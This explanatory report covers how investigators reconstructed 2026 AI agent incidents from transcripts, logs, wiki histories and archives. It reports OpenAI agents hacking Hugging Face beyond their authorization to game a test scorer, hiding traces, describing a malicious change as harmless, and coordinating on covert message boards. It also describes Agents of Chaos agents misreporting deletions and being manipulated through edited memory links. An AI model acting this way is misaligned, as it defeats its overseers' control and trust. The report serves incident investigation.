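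Runtime logs are much more fragile. Each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files older than 24 hours. It also keeps the logs in a temporary folder, which many Linux systems empty when the machine restarts. The owner of a misbehaving agent is likely to restart it, which may destroy the logs. They are worth saving because investigators can use them to check the transcript. If a tool call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript.

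An OpenClaw agent can also start helper agents. The software keeps a list of them, but by default it clears each entry about an hour after creating it. The helper's transcript often survives, but the parent agent's instructions appear in it under the label "user", so an investigator could mistake them for the owner's words.

Other evidence is never saved. OpenClaw does not store the assembled context. It saves the reasoning that the model's provider returns, but the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the full chain of thought. If an owner edits a memory file by hand, the transcript does not record the edit.

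Gruber and Hilgert could not fill these gaps by repeating the experiment, because the same request did not always leave the same traces. A request for a reminder could produce either a scheduled task or a new line in HEARTBEAT.md. They tested a version of OpenClaw from early February 2026, and the code has changed quickly since. OpenClaw still keeps more records than some alternatives. Gruber and Hilgert review an earlier forensic study of Microsoft's AutoGen framework that recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls. Agentverse, a hosting platform for agents, offers a rolling window of logs with no searchable history, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026).

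### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access an investigator may have. White-box access includes the model's weights, its training data and the records of how the developer made it. Grey-box access includes the deployment's prompts, logs, tool calls and retrieval store, but not the model's internals. Black-box access includes only inputs and outputs.

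In their invented example, a financial firm uses an assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which has grey-box access, finds that a suspicious document in the retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's provider, which has white-box access, links the behaviour to poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data. A regulator with black-box access can show a pattern of harmful advice, but not whether the fault lies in the model or in what the firm gave it. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

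The people harmed by a failure therefore often can't get the evidence that would best explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun infer this from who holds which records, and they have not yet tested their scheme on a set of real investigations. The wiki incident fits their conclusion, since the people who found the messages had no access to the reasoning behind them. But the conclusion holds best for faults that begin in training. When the cause is a planted post, the training data may add little, and the best evidence could be on the victim's laptop.

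The model in the example was updated, and investigators also lack a record of which version was running at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved material that produced it. Without one, an outsider who tests the model today has to assume that it is the same model that caused the harm.

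### What an ecosystem adds

A perfect record of one agent will miss the cause of an incident if another agent caused it. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They extend the list of Ezell and colleagues with every read and write of an agent's memory, the chain of delegation (who asked whom to do what) and all messages between agents.

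Messages can be hard to collect because agents do not always send them through a channel meant for messages. In the wiki incident, a log of tool calls would have shown edits to a website, and somebody would have had to realise that other agents were reading them. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording at five points that an agent has to pass through to act: calls to the model, tool calls, messages, memory writes and delegation. Recorders outside the agents' control would number the entries in each channel consecutively, so that a missing entry would leave a gap in the numbering. HANSARD is a design, and it would miss activity in any channel without a recorder. It would still improve on ordinary logs, which give no sign that an entry is missing.

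Shared add-ons and instructions need a version history, because a skill can become harmful while keeping the same name. For each run, an investigator needs the exact text the agent loaded, or at least a version number that identifies a saved copy.

Platforms also need to log what they moderate and delete, including the time, the content and the person or rule responsible. Otherwise nobody can tell a removed post from one that never existed, and a moderator who takes down a dangerous post may destroy the only copy of the evidence.

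Investigators also need to know who owns each account. If forty accounts repeat an instruction, it may have spread among different owners, or one person may own all the accounts. Display names are useless for this because anyone can change them, so the platform has to keep a permanent account number and a link from each agent to its owner.

Finally, investigators have to join records from different owners. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to combine the logs of all the agents it reached. With a web standard called Trace Context, each program passes an identifier to the next program it calls, which makes the logs easier to join. This works well inside a company but doesn't help with a forum post, because the agent that reads the post starts a new trace with no link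 to the run that wrote it. The best substitute is the post's number, if the reading agent's transcript includes it.

Differences between clocks can make events appear out of order. If a forum's clock is two minutes ahead of a laptop's, the laptop's agent can appear to quote a post before it was posted. A page that the agent fetched may contain the forum's time, which an investigator can compare with the laptop's time for the same tool call. Air accident investigators similarly align recordings by using the press of a radio button, which appears in more than one of them.

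### One instruction, two agents

Suppose that on 1 May somebody posts advice on Moltbook telling agents that look after email to protect their owners' privacy by deleting everything more than 30 days old. Ana's agent reads the post and saves the advice in MEMORY.md, its long-term memory file. On 10 May Ben's agent asks on a shared Discord server how to tidy a mailbox. Ana's agent repeats the advice, and Ben's agent deletes three years of mail. Ben notices on 14 June, when he looks for an old receipt.

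| Trace | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's mailbox and its server logs | Ben's email company | Depends on the company | What did the agent actually delete? |
| Transcript of Ben's agent | Ben | Until Ben erases the file | Did it act on the Discord message or on something else? |
| Discord messages | Discord, with copies in both transcripts | Until someone deletes them | How did the advice pass between the agents? |
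| Current MEMORY.md of Ana's agent | Ana | Until the next edit | What is the agent still carrying forward? |
| Transcript of Ana's agent | Ana | Until Ana erases the file | Did the advice come from the post? |
| OpenClaw runtime logs | Ana and Ben, separately | About 24 hours | Is either transcript missing a tool call? |
| Assembled context | Usually nobody | One request | Was the advice in front of the model when it replied? |
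| Requests to the model | The model's provider | Often weeks | Do the transcripts match what the model received? |
| The post and its edits | Meta | Until the author or a moderator removes it | What did the instruction say on 1 May? |
| Account and deletion records | Meta | Depends on Meta | Who posted it, and did anyone change or remove it? |
| Model weights | The model's developer | Until the developer deletes them | Would the same model do it again? |

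By 14 June the runtime logs are long gone. If the provider keeps requests for 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, it deleted the last relevant ones on 9 June, five days before Ben looked for his receipt. The investigation then depends on the two transcripts.

Investigators can follow the transcript of Ben's agent to the Discord message, and the message to Ana's agent. Her agent's transcript should include the tool call that fetched the post and, soon afterwards, another that wrote the advice to memory. If MEMORY.md contains the advice but the transcript has no such write, someone probably typed it in by hand, and the post may be unrelated. The advice could also have come from a skill, or from the model itself, since "delete old mail" is a common idea.

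An investigator can test this last possibility by asking the same model Ben's question many times, with and without the advice in its memory. A clear difference between the two sets of replies would show that the advice could have caused the original reply. The investigator would still need the transcript to show that the agent had read the advice.

If Ana has since wiped her laptop, an investigator working back from Ben's side can trace events only as far as her agent's message. The post may still be on Moltbook, but nothing distinguishes it from millions of others.

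### Agents of Chaos

Something close to this happened in February 2026, while people were keeping records. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents called Ash, Flux, Jarvis, Quinn, Doug and Mira. The agents had access to email and Discord, and each had its own virtual machine. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

A researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The text was in an online document that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The researcher then added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. When reminded of a "Security Test Day", Ash sent Flux a manipulative email meant to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because of a list of banned members, and gave Jarvis the link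 to the document without being told to.

Ash's memory file contained only a link, so a snapshot of that file would have looked harmless. The harmful text was in the linked online document, which changed after Ash saved the link. An investigator would need dated copies of both an agent's memory and whatever that memory points to.

In another case, a researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. In a channel where they had already talked, Ash noticed the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, then wiped its memory files and took on a new identity at the impostor's request. The project's dashboard, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), has a copy of the memory file from a week earlier and two more from the day of the attack, ten minutes apart. In the last copy, the agent is still called "Amber". Ash got its name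 back in a separate session, but the dashboard records no overwrite of the memory file from that session, so the copies closely date the takeover but not the repair.

The records also exposed false reports by the agents. Ash said it had destroyed an email containing a secret, but it had only reset its own email software. Its owner logged in to the mail service and found the message still there. Ash later told a researcher that it had deleted what it knew about him. The list of changes to its memory file showed that it had removed names and other details, but the whole conversation was still in the current session's context.

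The record is worse on Moltbook, which the researchers did not control. Ash posted there about the email incident, creating and removing several versions. In a post that no longer exists, another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Shapira and colleagues can show that post only because they kept an image of it.

The study shows record-keeping under favourable conditions, because the researchers ran the agents' machines and staged the attacks themselves, so they knew where to look. They could usually tell which message led to which action, which investigators without such access often cannot do. They set out to show that such failures can happen, and their results don't show how often they do.

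### How much space the records take

Language models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. A long agent run might come to 5 million tokens. At 4 bytes a token, which is about right for plain English, its transcript would take 20 megabytes before compression. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack produced a transcript that long, together they would take 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Images would add to this.

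Snapshots of whole environments need far more storage than transcripts. If each agent runs in a 10-gigabyte container (an isolated software environment), one snapshot from each of 1,000 agents takes up 10 terabytes, 500 times as much as the transcripts. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the snapshots would cost $200 a month to store and the transcripts 40 cents. But much of a container is standard software. If 9 of the 10 gigabytes are the same in every container, a system that stores identical data only once needs about 1 terabyte.

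Software can save the assembled context without using much more storage than the transcript. Suppose a run makes 1,000 requests with an average context of 100,000 tokens. Storing every request in full takes 400 megabytes, twenty times the size of the transcript, mostly because the same conversation is stored repeatedly. If the software instead saves each piece of text once, along with a list of the pieces in each request, the total is little more than the transcript.

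Memory files take almost no storage. The Agents of Chaos dashboard shows 707 edits to text files by three agents over 22 days. Even saving a new 10-kilobyte copy after every edit would have taken only about 7 megabytes.

If each of the 4.5 million agents that join OpenClaw every week produced just one 20-megabyte transcript, they would add 90 terabytes a week. A large company could afford to store that much, but individual owners hold most of these files and have no reason to keep them.

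## What records did investigators of the 2026 agent incidents have?

At least six groups published investigations of the Hugging Face attack, the wiki incident or related activity in 2026, and each started from different records. Hugging Face had logs of what the intruders did on its servers, but could not tell whose agents they were. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their chains of thought, but did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended. The people who discovered the wiki messages had no such logs or transcripts, and worked from the records a 25-year-old website happened to keep.

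### What Hugging Face could see

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company's main record was a log of more than 17,000 actions the intruders had taken on its systems. Staff used this log to work out how the intruders had got in, which credentials they had touched and how they had moved between groups of servers over a weekend. They also separated real damage from decoys, and found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

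Hugging Face's investigators could not identify the model behind the agents. OpenAI explained in its technical report of 26 August that most of the agents ran on a research model it had never released. Hugging Face had reasonably but wrongly suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days and didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Investigators working at OpenAI ran into similar filters two weeks later and could continue only because OpenAI switched the filters off. Anyone preparing to investigate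 such an attack should probably have a model they can run themselves or a provider's agreement to switch off its filters.

Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, which included examples of the commands the agents had run. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the account's 23 printed pages with how little OpenAI had published by then.

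### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem well before the attack. The company's technical report gives these dates:

- **12 May:** An agent in training left a note on an internal server that supplies software packages, asking other agents for a file. The next day other agents found such notes and began to add their own, and the server became an improvised message board.
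- **26 May:** At about this time an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** The server had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained administrator rights on it. They took it offline and preserved its storage.
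- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents set up a new message board the following day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. The company acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI already had the records and some of its staff had read them, but no one put the May, June and July observations together. Better logging would therefore not have helped much.

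OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led its responders back to the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Neither company's logs were enough on their own, but investigators could join them because both contained the same credentials and account name.

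OpenAI's response then put some evidence at risk. Responders reimaged the compromised machines, replacing everything on the disks, and began to rebuild the affected cluster, its database and its storage. They had good reason to hurry, because agents had regained administrator access the day before, but any evidence on the reimaged disks survived only if somebody had copied it first. OpenAI did preserve the files in the outside storage account before removing them from public view.

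### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. The three outside investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. With OpenAI's permission, they spent six days at its offices over three visits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

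| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board entries available |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 at first, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

The 1.2 million entries came from a copy OpenAI made on 20 July of the message board's storage area, which held about 20 million files and folders. Agents had marked these entries as messages by starting each one with "zz". Most were fragments, because an entry could hold only a little text and agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues put the pieces together and recovered about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages, plus a few thousand items they could not classify with confidence. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the 18.8 million unmarked entries, which did not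 look like deliberate messages.

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This is a sensible way to find the agents that broke in, but it can miss those that planned the work or supplied the tools. During the second visit, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and judged that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of these to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, the first selection contained roughly 30% of the attack activity.

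Wijk and colleagues asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to proceed with the existing data because collecting the rest would take substantial time. On 12 August, OpenAI gave them its own estimate of the shortfall and invited them back to see a more complete set. OpenAI seems to have been more willing to fill the gap once it had been measured.

The new set used a much simpler rule, including every transcript from the relevant tests between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The two sets overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

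### What the larger set changed

Once Wijk and colleagues had identified most of the authors, they could see who had written and read each message. They could then sort the messages by project and put the projects in order. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, a number nobody could have counted from 285 transcripts.

The additional transcripts also corrected a misreading. Many messages referred to "PHASEONE", and from the message board alone, the investigators had taken this for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for one particular agent, an important coordinator that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

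The chains of thought showed the agents' motive, which Hugging Face's logs could not. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a given program through a specified weakness. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer and hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 included learning about the scorer or gaining access to it among their reasons. An AI model classified the reasons and nobody checked its labels closely, so the figure is approximate.

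The reasoning also shows that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. An investigator with only Hugging Face's log could not have told whether an agent had misunderstood its permissions or knowingly ignored them, because the commands would have been the same.

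### Measuring what was missing

Wijk and colleagues repeated their sampling test on another 100 messages drawn at random from the final set, excluding files. They had an AI model search every transcript for the moment when an agent wrote each message. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified an agent in the dataset that had written the message or a script that posted it, but not the exact action. It could not identify an author for the remaining message.

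Investigators estimated that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts captured only slightly over 90% of it, because an agent can be in the dataset while part of its transcript is missing. The second figure matters more for reconstructing a particular hour.

With a sample of only 100, the standard 95% confidence interval for 93 successes runs from about 86% to 97%. For 99 successes, it starts at about 94.6%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%".

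Both sets of records used in the test also depended on the message board. The messages were posted there, and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address. An agent that joined the attack without accessing the board could be missing from both sets, and the test would not detect the gap. The earlier selection reduces this risk somewhat, because it was based on signs of the break-in and contributed about 100 transcripts that the later search did not return.

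Agents also communicated through other parts of the package server, including a message board that was active five hours before the main one, and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server. Wijk and colleagues thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but they did not investigate it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that only a small minority of communication took place outside the server.

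### Putting times to the actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. This is a serious gap when studying an ecosystem, because investigators can't tell which agent learned something from another without knowing which acted first.

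Wijk and colleagues estimated the times of transcript entries from moments when an agent happened to be shown the time, such as when it asked its computer for the date or received a web page stamped with the current time. They treated these moments as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly. If entry 400 shows 10:00 and entry 500 shows 10:20, they would estimate 10:10 for entry 450. The estimates are inaccurate when one step takes much longer than the others. If a single command between entries 400 and 450 had run for 15 minutes, the correct time for entry 450 would be about 10:17.

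To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, and a hidden time in a cluster has close neighbours.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as an outside check. Ten were fixed points, which were accurate to within a few seconds, and ten were estimates, which were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to follow the attack through a day, but not to determine which of two agents found something first if they were a minute apart. Near the beginning or end of a transcript, the error may still be hours.

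### Gaps that remained

Some of the missing activity disappeared when containers reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped the latest part of its transcript, but any messages it had sent stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from a single agent that had lost work in a reset. In its later chain of thought, the agent mentioned finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues separately estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts appear to stop too soon. Three sampled messages reached the board between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after the transcripts of their likely authors ended.

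Agents could have edited or deleted messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack. By 19 July, they had administrator rights on the system that stored the messages. In the transcripts up to 13 July, Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to change or delete messages but never succeed. The investigators thought later changes were unlikely because the agents had little to gain, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made. Agents had also altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

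OpenAI chose to investigate the period from 26 June, when a model first gained administrator rights on the package server, to 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the messages that agents had exchanged during training since May, or how training had produced the behaviour.

The largest gap for anyone who wants to know how the failure started is in the training records. According to OpenAI's report, the research model was in training while the unintended message board and internet access were available. The agents may have learned during those weeks that such a board was worth looking for. The training transcripts might show whether they did, if OpenAI has kept them, but no outsider has reported on them.

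Redactions removed further details from the public report. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the authors paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed the number of resets, the method for estimating how long they lasted, and some of the background on the research model's training, all to protect its intellectual property. The authors state on the first page that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check this, though the authors had seen the full transcripts.

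Nor could the investigators put questions to the research model or run it again. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down its work with that family of models and locked away the weights, and it told them that its own researchers had no access either. After an attack like this, locking the model away was a sensible precaution. It also meant that nobody could repeat a run with the message board removed, or with a task that was possible, to see whether the agents would behave differently. (A later section takes up the case for keeping old models available to investigators.)

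### Who reads a thousand transcripts?

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours for each one and about 160 working years for all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Assuming the same average length, that cut one pass through all the transcripts from almost three hours to about 15 minutes.

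These AI readers made mistakes that a careful person with enough time would probably have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that also had to be read.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

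GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They could have reduced this worry by giving a sample of the same transcripts to another company's model and comparing the results, though OpenAI would have had to share the data outside the company or allow the other model onto its systems. Hugging Face did not have this problem because it had used an unrelated model to read its own log.

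### The same attack from public traces

A month after these reports, eight outside researchers published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which relies entirely on public information. The agents had left material on public services while they worked, and the researchers collected it into a redacted dataset that anyone can download. They describe behaviour the public had not known about, such as the agents ignoring a warning from Hugging Face and trying to remove traces of their own work.

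Company records and public traces complement each other even for a single attack. The public traces are biased because they include only what agents put on sites that outsiders can read. OpenAI also removed some of the agents' files from public view in July. Leaving stolen credentials online would have been irresponsible, but now only OpenAI and anyone it shared the files with can study them in full.

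### The wiki incident, from edit histories

Outsiders investigated the wiki incident without help from OpenAI. Von Arx and her colleague Cormac Slade Byrd came across DseWiki in late August while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The agents had been active there from May to early July.

By then the site's administrator had deleted many of the agents' pages. But a wiki normally stores earlier versions of each page, and these can survive when the page is deleted. The researchers used these versions to rebuild the deleted pages, and recovered about 18,000 posts from the several sites the agents had used. They published a copy without ordinary users' contributions or the personal information they could find. They kept the record of the administrator's deletions, which shows what the agents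 were reacting to. On 19 June, for instance, an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ.

The histories were incomplete. According to collusion.wiki, DseWiki kept only edits of more than 64 characters, and another wiki, Fractal, kept only those of more than 100. If someone deleted a page made up of shorter edits, it could not be rebuilt. Only a few pages were lost this way, but short messages can be important. On 12 May, near the start of the incident on OpenAI's package server, an agent left a note there that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Unless the filename was very long, the note would have been too short for either wiki to keep.

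The best evidence of what OpenAI knew came from the old site's practice of publishing visitors' network addresses, which most websites keep private. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, visits came from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. Von Arx and her co-authors inferred that OpenAI had found the messages and probably intervened. This inference was circumstantial, because an address does not show who was reading or how they interpreted what they read, but OpenAI employees later told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks.

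Without the chains of thought, the researchers could not tell whether the agents were in training or under test. They could reconstruct the task, a series of timed questions that required looking things up on the web, because the agents discussed it. They could see agents sharing answers, but not whether the agents understood this as cheating. The Hugging Face transcripts often made that kind of thing clear. The researchers also had to infer from dates and habits that these agents were probably a separate group from the ones that had attacked Hugging Face.

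Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, mentioned hints of other affected wikis within hours of publication. Fortune reported nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, where agents were working together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents had also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, adding their own text to each request. The university's public statistics page recorded this text, which included queries about crime data and somebody's access key. Nobody had set up the page to preserve evidence. It helped investigators, but it also made the access key public.

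### Wikimedia searches its own records

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reviewed its own records after these reports and published the results on 5 October. Because it owns the sites, it could examine requests and failed attempts as well as finished edits.

Greig (2026), writing for the Wikimedia Foundation, reports that agents had made unapproved edits, some of them attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents had also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, in a similar way. They had read millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries, and this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Some agents wrote notes about their tasks in Etherpad, but the foundation found no evidence that agents had used its sites to coordinate or had stolen information.

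The edits were on wiki pages that general readers do not see, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Greig's report that the edits "were not published" might therefore mislead readers into thinking that they never appeared on the wikis. The foundation also wrote that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, but the summary line of Muncaster's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (2026) omits this caution and refers to "OpenAI agents". OpenAI could confirm or correct the attribution from its own transcripts, but it did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

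Wikimedia released a list of the edits, so others can check that part of its work. The requests and the Etherpad notes are harder for outsiders to verify. The foundation was also concerned about how much effort the search had taken, and said that many websites have neither the staff nor the money to do the same. The number of sites known to be affected therefore depends partly on which owners have the resources to search.

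### Scope, disclosure and independence

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how open the company has been, though few companies have shown outside researchers so much about their own failures. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had played a part in the Hugging Face attack, one day after making the connection. It later gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, published a technical report and opened its transcripts to outsiders.

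The criticism is strongest on the wiki incident, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the denial, as Fortune reports it, does not address the claim about executives. No public record establishes whether executives pressured employees.

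Von Arx and her co-authors also note that neither OpenAI's technical report nor the METR and Redwood investigation explicitly mentions the wiki. OpenAI limited its report to the Hugging Face attack and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. That division is fair, but the report's discussion of the package server goes back to May, and the wiki messages date from the same weeks. A reader in August would have had no reason to suspect that other agents had been doing something similar in public.

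METR and Redwood did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of incidents because the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover it. The questions also did not cover the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI itself had added one question, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

METR took no payment for the inquiry, but OpenAI provided the computing credit. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone as well as on facts. The NTSB, by comparison, allows companies only a factual check. Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this worry affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing, but they stand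 by their conclusions.

There are good reasons to take those conclusions seriously. The report is unflattering to OpenAI's agents, it describes its own weaknesses at length, and the date Hugging Face cut off the intruders agrees with the transcripts. The investigation's weakness is that every stage depended on OpenAI's consent. Wijk and colleagues could not demand records the way an air accident investigator can demand flight recorders. If OpenAI had not invited them back in August, they would have had to base their report on 285 transcripts.

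## How much of an agent platform can a web archive capture?

The wiki investigators could rebuild deleted pages because the wikis had stored earlier versions. Few platforms make such a history public, so outsiders who want a record of an agent platform usually have to copy it while it is running, with a crawler or through the site's API.

### Two ways to copy a website

A crawler is a program that opens a web page, saves it and then follows its links to do the same with other pages. Archives store the results in WARC files, a standard format that holds each of the crawler's requests and the complete response, with the address and the time. The response usually includes the time according to the website's server, which helps to align it with other records. The best-known collection is the Wayback Machine, where the Internet Archive, an American non-profit library, shows dated copies of web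 pages.

A collector requests data from the site's application programming interface (API) rather than opening its pages. Other software, including Moltbook's agents, uses the API to read and post. The API returns structured data, with separate fields for a post's number, author, text, score and time, which is much easier to search and count than a saved page. But a collector gets only the fields the platform offers, and many collectors keep only selected values and discard the original response. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Moltbook with Reddit, saved every response whole, which is about as close as a collector comes to a WARC file.

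Both methods miss private messages and other material behind a login, unless somebody with an account lets the archivist use it. They also miss posts that their authors delete before the first visit, and changes that don't last until the next one. If a page changes on Monday and changes back on Tuesday, a crawler that visits every Wednesday won't record the change. Crawlers also have trouble with pages that load their content after opening, and a simple one may save the empty frame of a forum without any of the posts.

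Unlike some sites, Moltbook has no event stream that notifies programs of each new post, according to *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, so a collector has to check repeatedly for new posts.

### Websites that shut archives out

Site owners usually block a crawler in robots.txt, a public file that lists which programs may visit which pages. USA Today Co., the largest newspaper group in the United States, blocked two of the Internet Archive's crawlers this way in 2025, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Some of the group's sites are also excluded from the Wayback Machine, so the public can't see any earlier copies either. A search there for the Des Moines Register, for example, returns a message that the address "has been excluded".

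By April 2026, 241 sites were refusing the Internet Archive's crawler, including the New York Times (Fortune, 2026). A month later, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) named McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing among the American chains doing the same. Heise's *Fighting AI training* adds that some European media are on the list. These counts overstate the number of separate decisions, because USA Today Co. owned 87% of the blocking sites in the dataset Techdirt describes. They also cover only news. Reddit barred the Wayback Machine in 2025, which is probably a bigger loss for research on agents than any one newspaper, since people who run agents discuss them there.

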